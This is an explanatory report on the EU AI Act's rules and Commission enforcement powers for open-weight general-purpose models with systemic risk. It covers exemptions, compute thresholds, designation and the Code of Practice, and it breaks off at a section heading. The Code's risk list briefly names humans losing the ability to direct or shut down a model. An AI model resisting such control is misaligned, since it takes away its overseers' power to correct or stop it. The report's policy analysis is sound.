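# EU AI Office powers over open-weight general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

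## The AI Act, the AI Office and what it means to release model weights

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because those models may pose a "systemic risk". *Article 3* (European Commission online edition) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. Some developers run such models only on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. Who can stop a developer from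 publishing a powerful model in the EU, and when?

A provider does not need permission before releasing a model's weights. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, require its provider to reduce the risks or take it off the market, and fine the provider. How much those powers can achieve depends heavily on whether the Commission uses them before or after the provider releases the weights.

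### Weights, and two ways of supplying a model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs become useful. The software that runs the weights is comparatively short and widely available, so anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, copy it, or train it further on data they choose.

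Most people use AI models without having the weights. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return the answer. The developer can see the traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, quickly replace the model with a corrected version or switch it off. A developer who uploads the weights to a public repository can do none of this with the copies that others download. Users decide whether to run a filter on those copies, and nobody can recall them.

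EU legislators have accepted, in a recital about one prohibition, that a provider can correct less once it no longer controls a system. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. In a recital on that ban, the legislators single out providers "retaining effective control" through a platform or a web interface, who can follow up reports of misuse. They add that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. The recital covers only systems and this one ban, so it sets no rule for models with systemic risk.

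The AI Act still covers open-weight models, because under Article 3 a model counts as general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. The Act's "free and open-source" category is narrower, and whether a model qualifies depends on its licence terms and on what else the developer publishes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the detailed tests. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

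The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a model, including restrictions to non-commercial or research-only use, bans on redistribution, a requirement to get an additional licence once a service exceeds a set number of monthly users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. The developer must also make the model available free of charge and publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and how to use it.

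Suppose a company posts its model's weights on a public site under a licence that lets anyone use them except very large businesses, which must negotiate their own terms. The model is open-weight because anyone can download it, but under the Commission's interpretation it is not open-source, so the company cannot claim the exemptions for open-source models.

A licence may still require credit to the original developer, or require that modified versions be distributed on the same terms. It may also restrict use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. This is slightly at odds with another paragraph of the same guidelines, in which the Commission calls for no restrictions on use beyond attribution and distribution on comparable terms. A developer who writes "no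 weapons research" into a licence probably keeps the open-source label, but would have to justify the wording.

A model can qualify as open-source under the Act without its developer releasing the training data. The European Commission acknowledges that an open-source release need not reveal much about this data, and gives this as the reason even open-source providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. "Open-source" therefore has a weaker meaning in the Act than a software engineer might expect, since nobody could rebuild the model from what its developer has to publish. The label matters less for models with systemic risk, because the exemptions from the Act's documentation duties do not extend to them.

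### A product law without a licence

The AI Act is modelled on EU product-safety law, in which duties attach when a product first reaches the market. The General Product Safety Regulation defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available of a product on the Union market". The AI Act uses the same definition, with "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" in place of "a product".

A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, just as a toy manufacturer does not need it to sell a toy. The developer must comply with its duties and, for the most powerful models, notify the Commission. A developer that knows training will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The deadline can fall before training has finished, since developers plan their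 computing long in advance. According to the Commission's account of the procedure, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. That decision determines only which duties apply.

Under the Act, some high-risk AI systems, a class that includes certain biometric tools, need an assessment by an outside body before they go on sale. The European Parliament and Council made the AI Office responsible for those assessments where it supervises the system, but they created no similar approval step for models.

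### Who counts as a provider, and from what moment

The duties fall on the provider, which the European Commission's text of Article 3 defines as the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means making the model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available on the market" means supplying the model to users or distributors in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

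Releasing weights for free does not take a model outside the Act. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its cloud service, or to win over programmers, is still supplying them in the course of its business. The limits of "commercial activity" are less clear. To interpret "placing on the market", the European Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, and to case-by-case assessment. It says in a footnote that models trained purely for research by academic groups and research non-profits are unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But the Commission wrote that footnote to explain how it chose a threshold, so a university that relied on it as an exemption would be taking a risk. Few universities are likely to face this question for models trained at the scale that suggests systemic risk.

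The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it for the first time to a public hub or repository for direct download. The developer who uploads the model is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. Making a model available for the first time through an API or a chatbot on a website also counts. Internal use counts if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union.

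When a developer becomes a provider depends on whether it supplies the model in some other way before publishing the weights. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through everything its developer does to it afterwards. A developer that sells API access in January and publishes the weights in June therefore placed the model on the market in January, and by June it has had a provider's duties for months. If uploading the weights is the first supply, the developer becomes a provider just as copies begin to spread.

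People who download model weights and adapt them mostly fall outside the definition of a provider. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it doubts that many modifications currently do. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3 × 10^24, far more than users need for ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. A small modification can still remove a safeguard, but the Commission will usually not treat the person who makes it as a provider unless the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk.

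A developer that supplies the EU market is a provider, whether it is based in California, Hangzhou or the EU itself. A developer outside the EU can try to avoid this by ruling out distribution and use of its model there. If it has done so "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company still builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

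### The AI Office inside the Commission

The Commission and the member states divide enforcement of the Act between them. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished applications. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3 describes it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff monitor providers, run evaluations and hold talks with companies, while the Commission formally decides whether to designate a model as carrying systemic risk, request measures from a provider, make a provider's commitments binding or impose a fine. Commentators often skip this distinction. For example, a client alert of 3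 August 2026 from the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists fines among the things the AI Office may impose. This shorthand is harmless, but a company that challenges a fine will be challenging a decision of the Commission.

The Office also monitors some AI systems, a role the Digital Omnibus enlarged. The original Act covered systems whose provider had also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus extended this, with some exceptions, to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group, and added systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, much as a competition authority can, and the Office can impose daily penalty payments. The European Parliament and Council wrote those powers for systems and left the articles on models as they were. A company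 that only publishes weights therefore faces the model powers, which include no right to enter premises, while one that also runs a chatbot on its weights may face both sets of powers.

The Office probably has too few people to do all this. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) writes that the unit overseeing systemic-risk models is small and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

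### Dates and powers

The main dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the guidelines and the Omnibus itself.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply; the Commission can designate models but cannot yet enforce |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
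| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties on models were binding, but there was no means of enforcing them. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not prolong this gap for models. It amended the article on dates point by point and left the point on models unchanged. According to the amended text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on models still applies from 2 August 2025, while the supervisory powers and the article on fines still follow the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

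The powers over models, by article, are these:

- The Commission can request documents and information from a provider (Article 91).
- The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it for that purpose, including to source code (Article 92).
- The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties or mitigate a systemic risk (Article 93).
- It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (also Article 93).
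- It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

A provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model risks a fine for that alone, as Wilson Sonsini warns its clients. However, the European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues", which the AI Office has held with providers since 2025, as the Commission's first tool of choice. These dialogues would continue after 2 August 2026 and perhaps intensify, and the Commission would use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

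## When an open-weight model loses the open-source exemptions

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from three duties: writing technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, for providers based outside the EU, appointing a representative in the EU. Providers lose these exemptions if the model carries systemic risk. Some open-weight models never qualify because their licence or the way their developer makes money from them fails the Commission's tests.

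### The duties in three cases

The table below combines the guidelines with the shorter list in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities (Article 53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
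| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Article 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities (Article 53(3)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
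| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Article 55(1)(b)) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents (Article 55(1)(c)) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure (Article 55(1)(d)) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

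Once a model carries systemic risk, its provider has the same duties whether or not the weights are public. Some of these duties don't suit published weights well. For instance, the cybersecurity duty matters mainly before release, because after that anyone can download the weights without stealing them.

Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content even if they release the model under an open-source licence. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The Commission has begun to check on the summaries. In late August 2026, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

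### Charging for an open model

An open-weight model loses the exemptions if its licence allows only research use or if the provider charges for access. The European Commission interprets charging broadly to include a licence that is free for academics but not for businesses, and support that users must buy to get the model or keep it working. The Commission also counts hosting the model only on the provider's own site if visitors must pay or see advertisements.

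A provider also loses the open-source exemptions if it collects personal data from people who want the model, unless it uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. It may verify who downloads the weights, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. If it passes the names of those people to its sales department, it probably loses the exemptions.

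Optional services do not count as monetisation. A company can give away one version of a model and sell a premium version with extra features, as long as the free version remains fully usable. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation either.

The developer must also publish enough information with the weights for others to use the model. The European Commission expects this information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system.

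### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this threshold to change as models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

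In its notification, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. A provider that argues its model presents no systemic risk bears the burden of proof. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way, and advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. It then assesses whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption of systemic risk into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the compute threshold.

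The European Commission rejects the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The argument would be weak for an open-weight model anyway, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties. An open-source provider whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold must prepare its documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

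### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists these as the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data set, its training compute, its input and output types, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users.

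The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This test works for an API, where customers have accounts, but works badly for downloadable weights. People need not register with the developer to download them, and download counts don't show which users are businesses. The Commission would have to rely on the other criteria for a model that its developer supplies only as a download.

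Designation can end the exemptions for a model whose weights are already public. According to the European Commission, the extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, if it learns that the model poses systemic risk and the provider has not reported it. If the model had already met the high-impact condition, the provider's duties date back to when the model met it, and the provider may be fined for failing to notify the Commission.

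### Counting to 10^25

The European Commission offers an approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about four more.

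A model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token performs about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations per token. Dividing the threshold of 10^25 operations by that figure shows that the model crosses it at about 3.4 × 10^13, or 34 trillion, tokens.

The phrase "uses for each token" matters because many recent open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network's parameters, called the active parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models, in which every parameter is active. If the model above had one trillion parameters in total, using that total would put the threshold at 1.7 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the figure based on active parameters. The Commission's more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each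 pass. This implies counting only active parameters, because the parameters a token bypasses add no operations. However, the guidelines do not mention active parameters, so this is an inference.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's worked example uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes the chips achieve half that speed. At those values, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

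Besides pre-training compute, providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that they keep private, including samples they discard. Training the 49-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take 8.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Generating another 13 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, at two operations per parameter per token, would bring the total above the 10^25 threshold.

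Developers do not have to count some compute, including what they use for safety testing, failed experiments and training reward models, which score another model's answers during training. When they distil a model, which means training a smaller model to imitate it, they also do not have to count the compute that went into the original "parent" model. A distilled model can therefore have much of a stronger model's ability while remaining well below 10^25 floating-point operations.

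The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within a 30% margin of error. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

### Open-weight models above the line

Meta's Llama 3 405B is the clearest example. Digital Magazin's *Neu* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. With 405 billion parameters, all of them active, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Even if the estimate were 30% too high, the model would still be far above the threshold. It would not have had the exemptions anyway, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

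Estimates are much less reliable for models near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, and the accompanying files usually show how many are active. Outsiders know the number of training tokens only if the developer discloses it, and the compute used for synthetic data and later training is even harder to reconstruct. An outsider who sees 49 billion active parameters and a claim of "over 30 trillion tokens" cannot tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission can ask the developer for the missing figures, but a researcher or competitor would have to guess them.

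### Whether 10^25 is still the right number

The threshold stayed at 10^25 when the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, according to the consolidated text of 27 July in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

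Experts and EU governments have asked the Commission to update the compute threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. If those priorities hold, the Commission may revise the threshold but will keep relying on compute.

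The argument for raising the compute threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the level of compute that identified such models in 2023 no longer does. If the threshold stays where it is, more developers will lose the open-source exemptions each year for models well behind the best.

Digital Magazin points out that an efficient model below the threshold of 10^25 operations can have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Training methods have also improved, so a developer can get more out of 10^25 operations today than in 2023, and a higher threshold would exempt models more capable than those the legislators had in mind. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether systemic risk should be judged relative to the most advanced models or by what a model can do. The definition of high-impact capabilities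 is relative, but the existence of a better model does not reduce the harm someone could do with a given one.

A developer whose model is slightly above 10^25 can submit a rebuttal showing that the model is far from the frontier, and the Commission can release it from the extra duties without changing the threshold. However, the developer makes that argument when it notifies the Commission. The guidelines provide for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII, so a developer whose model was near the frontier at notification has no obvious way to shed the extra duties once other models overtake it.

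A numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and list the open-source exemptions as likely targets of it. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, so most of their evidence comes from other industries. For example, Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. The rule on distillation seems to offer an obvious opportunity for avoision. The Commission could respond by designating distilled models, but it would have to justify each designation.

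### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute, the level above which the Commission normally treats a modifier as a provider. If the 49-billion-parameter model had used exactly 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to train it on more than 11 trillion further tokens to exceed that threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold compute.

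The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. It reasons that a modification above the threshold changes the model's risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen, so it is fair to hold the modifier responsible. This reasoning is less convincing for small modifications that remove safeguards, because the original provider can easily foresee them and the person who makes them is usually not a provider.

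If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual threshold, a third of that compute, with a fixed one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. A third of Llama 3 405B's estimated compute is about 1.3 × 10^25, so if nobody could estimate the compute of a model that size, its modifiers would become providers at roughly a quarter of the usual threshold.

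Someone who becomes a provider in this way need only document the modification, and their copyright policy and training summary need only cover the new data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

Modifying a model that was below the compute threshold can also turn it into a model with systemic risk. The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a model builds on. If a developer starts from an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds 3 × 10^24, it has used more than a third of the original compute and brought the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under those rules, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk even though the original developer was not.

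### Models released before August 2025

Providers of older models, such as Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle, in which it includes later training by the same developer. An updated version of an old model therefore seems to keep the 2027 deadline, while a model from a new large pre-training run does not.

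Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

Some developers may prefer to retire old models. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open-weight image generators, said on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that they had deprecated both, partly to prepare for the AI Act. Copies that people had already downloaded still work.

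### A protein model that may escape classification

Only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk under the Act. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement leaves out some biological models. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes partial information about a protein's sequence, structure and function and predicts the rest, so users can design new proteins with it. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is available for download, but the company offers the 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions only through an API with safety filters.

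Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that their judgements are subjective, that no experiment has validated them, and that other researchers doubt such tools add much to real-world risk. They conclude that the provider should have to assess and mitigate the danger.

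They find that the legal obstacle is the meaning of "general-purpose". The Act requires "significant generality" without defining it. Under one recital, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training count as general enough, which would favour including ESM3. The European Commission's indicative test is narrower. It combines more than 10^23 operations of training compute with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission gives models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside. ESM3 fails the language test because it generates proteins.

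This also blocks designation, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. The Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues suggest the Commission could interpret "generality" to include a wide range of tasks within one field and then designate ESM3. It could also revise the guidelines, and they would prefer it to do both. They also consider amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on general-purpose status, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods.

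Their compute figure weakens part of the argument. They say the 1.4-billion version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the Commission's indicator. But with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the 6 × P × D formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21, roughly a fifteenth of the indicator. The larger number probably belongs to the 98-billion version, which would reach it in a little over two passes through the data.

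If so, the downloadable model fails both the compute and language criteria in the Commission's test, so dropping the language requirement alone would not bring it in. The Commission's guidelines allow for a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP that is nevertheless general, so the Commission could still treat this one as an exception, but it would have to explain why a small model confined to proteins performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The downloadable version is free only for academic and research use, so it would not qualify for the open-source exemptions, and they are not the cause of this gap in coverage.

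### Models that researchers publish

The Act separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that publishing a model may forfeit this exemption. The exemption does not cover placing a model on the market, and uploading weights to a public repository may count as doing so. Major machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to make such uploads.

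Wernick and Meding agree that it is unclear whether a free upload by a university is a "commercial activity". If it is, the open-source exemptions would reduce the burden on a research group that publishes a general-purpose model under a suitable licence and below the systemic-risk threshold. The group would not need the technical documentation, but it would still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary, which are real work for a small team.

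### What developers write on Hugging Face

Few developers mention the Act when they publish. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the public Hugging Face repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. They searched the descriptions ("cards"), discussions and change logs of models, datasets and hosted applications for the Act's name, abbreviation and number.

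The search found 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 changes. Two coders independently labelled each result and agreed in 96% of cases. They then discarded more than half of the results, mostly because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language. That left 1,394 cards out of more than 4.2 million (0.033%), 41 discussions and 132 changes.

Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility. These statements were typically a sentence or a short paragraph, and some owners just said that users were responsible for compliance. Only nine cards of any type included a claim that the Act did not apply. One owner relied on the 10^23 figure as if it were a threshold in the Act, when it is only an indicator in the Commission's guidelines.

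These numbers do not measure compliance. Many of the roughly three million model repositories probably contain small or specialised models, or light modifications whose makers are not providers. The study also counted only explicit mentions in English, so it would miss a developer who published a proper training summary without naming the Act.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers are silent because they believe the open-source exemptions cover them. They did not test this, but they give reasons to think these developers would often be wrong. Only 66% of the model repositories they collected had a model card, which is where developers usually put the usage information that the exemptions require. An earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a machine-readable licence. A developer who publishes weights without any licence has not given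 others the rights that the Act requires of an open-source release.

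## How the Code of Practice handles the decision to release weights

The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models, but the Act does not specify what level of risk rules out publishing the weights. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary, gives the fullest answer so far. Its signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

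### The four duties and the status of the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluations must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use, so a provider must consider any risk added by the way it releases the model. But Article 55 sets no level of risk at which a provider must withhold a model, and it lists no safeguards. Providers must decide for themselves what mitigation requires when anyone will be able to download and alter the model.

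Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in this detail. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. So if a signatory published weights in breach of its commitments under the Code, the Commission would presumably have to show a breach of the Act before fining it. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

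Signing the Code simplifies a provider's dealings with the Commission, because the Commission then focuses on whether the provider follows the Code. According to the European Commission, a signatory that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the matters that chapter covers. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission assesses its arguments.

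The Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and left the AI Board, which represents the member states, to make its own assessment. Nine independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which states at the outset that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could accept that a company had taken every step in the chapter and still find its safeguards too weak. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

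### Open models across the drafts

The Commission began the drafting process in July 2024. Thirteen independent experts led it through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions.

When the first draft came out in November 2024, the European Commission (2024) said the Code would reflect "notable exemptions for providers of open-source models". These turned out to be the exemptions already in the Act. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted open-source models from the transparency rules, but noted that unchanged text was not necessarily settled. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) limited that exemption to models without systemic risk and applied the safety rules to all providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code keeps this division,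 so an open licence does not exempt a provider from the safety chapter.

The final safety chapter contains a few clauses about models whose parameters are "publicly available for download". Because the drafters used this phrase instead of "open-source", a model's licence doesn't affect whether those clauses apply.

### Identifying and testing the risks

Signatories begin by identifying the systemic risks that their model poses. Four are compulsory for every model:

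- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers.

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

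The plan to publish weights first matters when providers consider where each risk might come from. Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) lists "release and distribution strategies" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with how easily an attacker could remove the model's guardrails, the number of users, and the number, skill and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Making the weights free to download probably increases most of these. But the appendix also lists a lack of transparency, which publishing weights can reduce because outside researchers can then examine the model directly.

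The Code's criteria also include whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. This refers to the harm itself, such as lasting damage to critical infrastructure. The Code does not mention that releasing weights is also irreversible.

Signatories then test the model, work out how each risk could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The most important instruction for open weights is in Appendix 3.2, which requires evaluators to be at least as good as potential misusers at getting the most out of the model. Someone with the weights can fine-tune them, attach software tools and run the model for as long as their hardware allows. An evaluator who only used a chat window would badly underestimate what that person could do.

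A developer can't avoid this by testing only the version of its model with safeguards in place, because the chapter's glossary generally defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with their safeguards removed. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless they searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is similar to one already considered safe.

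### Tiers, a margin and a decision

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers of capability for each of the four compulsory risks, such as "can break into a company network without human help". Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For other risks, signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They record the tiers and any other criteria in their Framework, with a justification, the safeguards each tier would need, and an estimate of when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

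Signatories define risk tiers mainly by capability, so publishing a model's weights does not necessarily move it into a higher tier. But some safeguards do not work once the weights are public, and the method of release also affects the safety margin that signatories add before deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The margin allows for tests that missed some of the model's ability, gains in capability after the assessment, and people getting round the safeguards. A developer cannot correct published weights as it can a hosted model, so the margin for published weights must also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a signatory could use the same margin for published weights and hosted models, but it would struggle to justify this.

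Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to a release rule. Signatories may develop, supply or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must do the same if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Before going ahead, they must ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable".

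This last requirement is much harder to meet for published weights. A company that expects attackers to bypass its safeguards within a year can plan to improve them if the model runs on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, it must be confident at release that the copies will still be acceptably safe a year later. The Code does not specify how far ahead a signatory must look.

One of their examples of a restriction is a change to the licence, which would do little to stop a criminal.

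### Safeguards that survive a download

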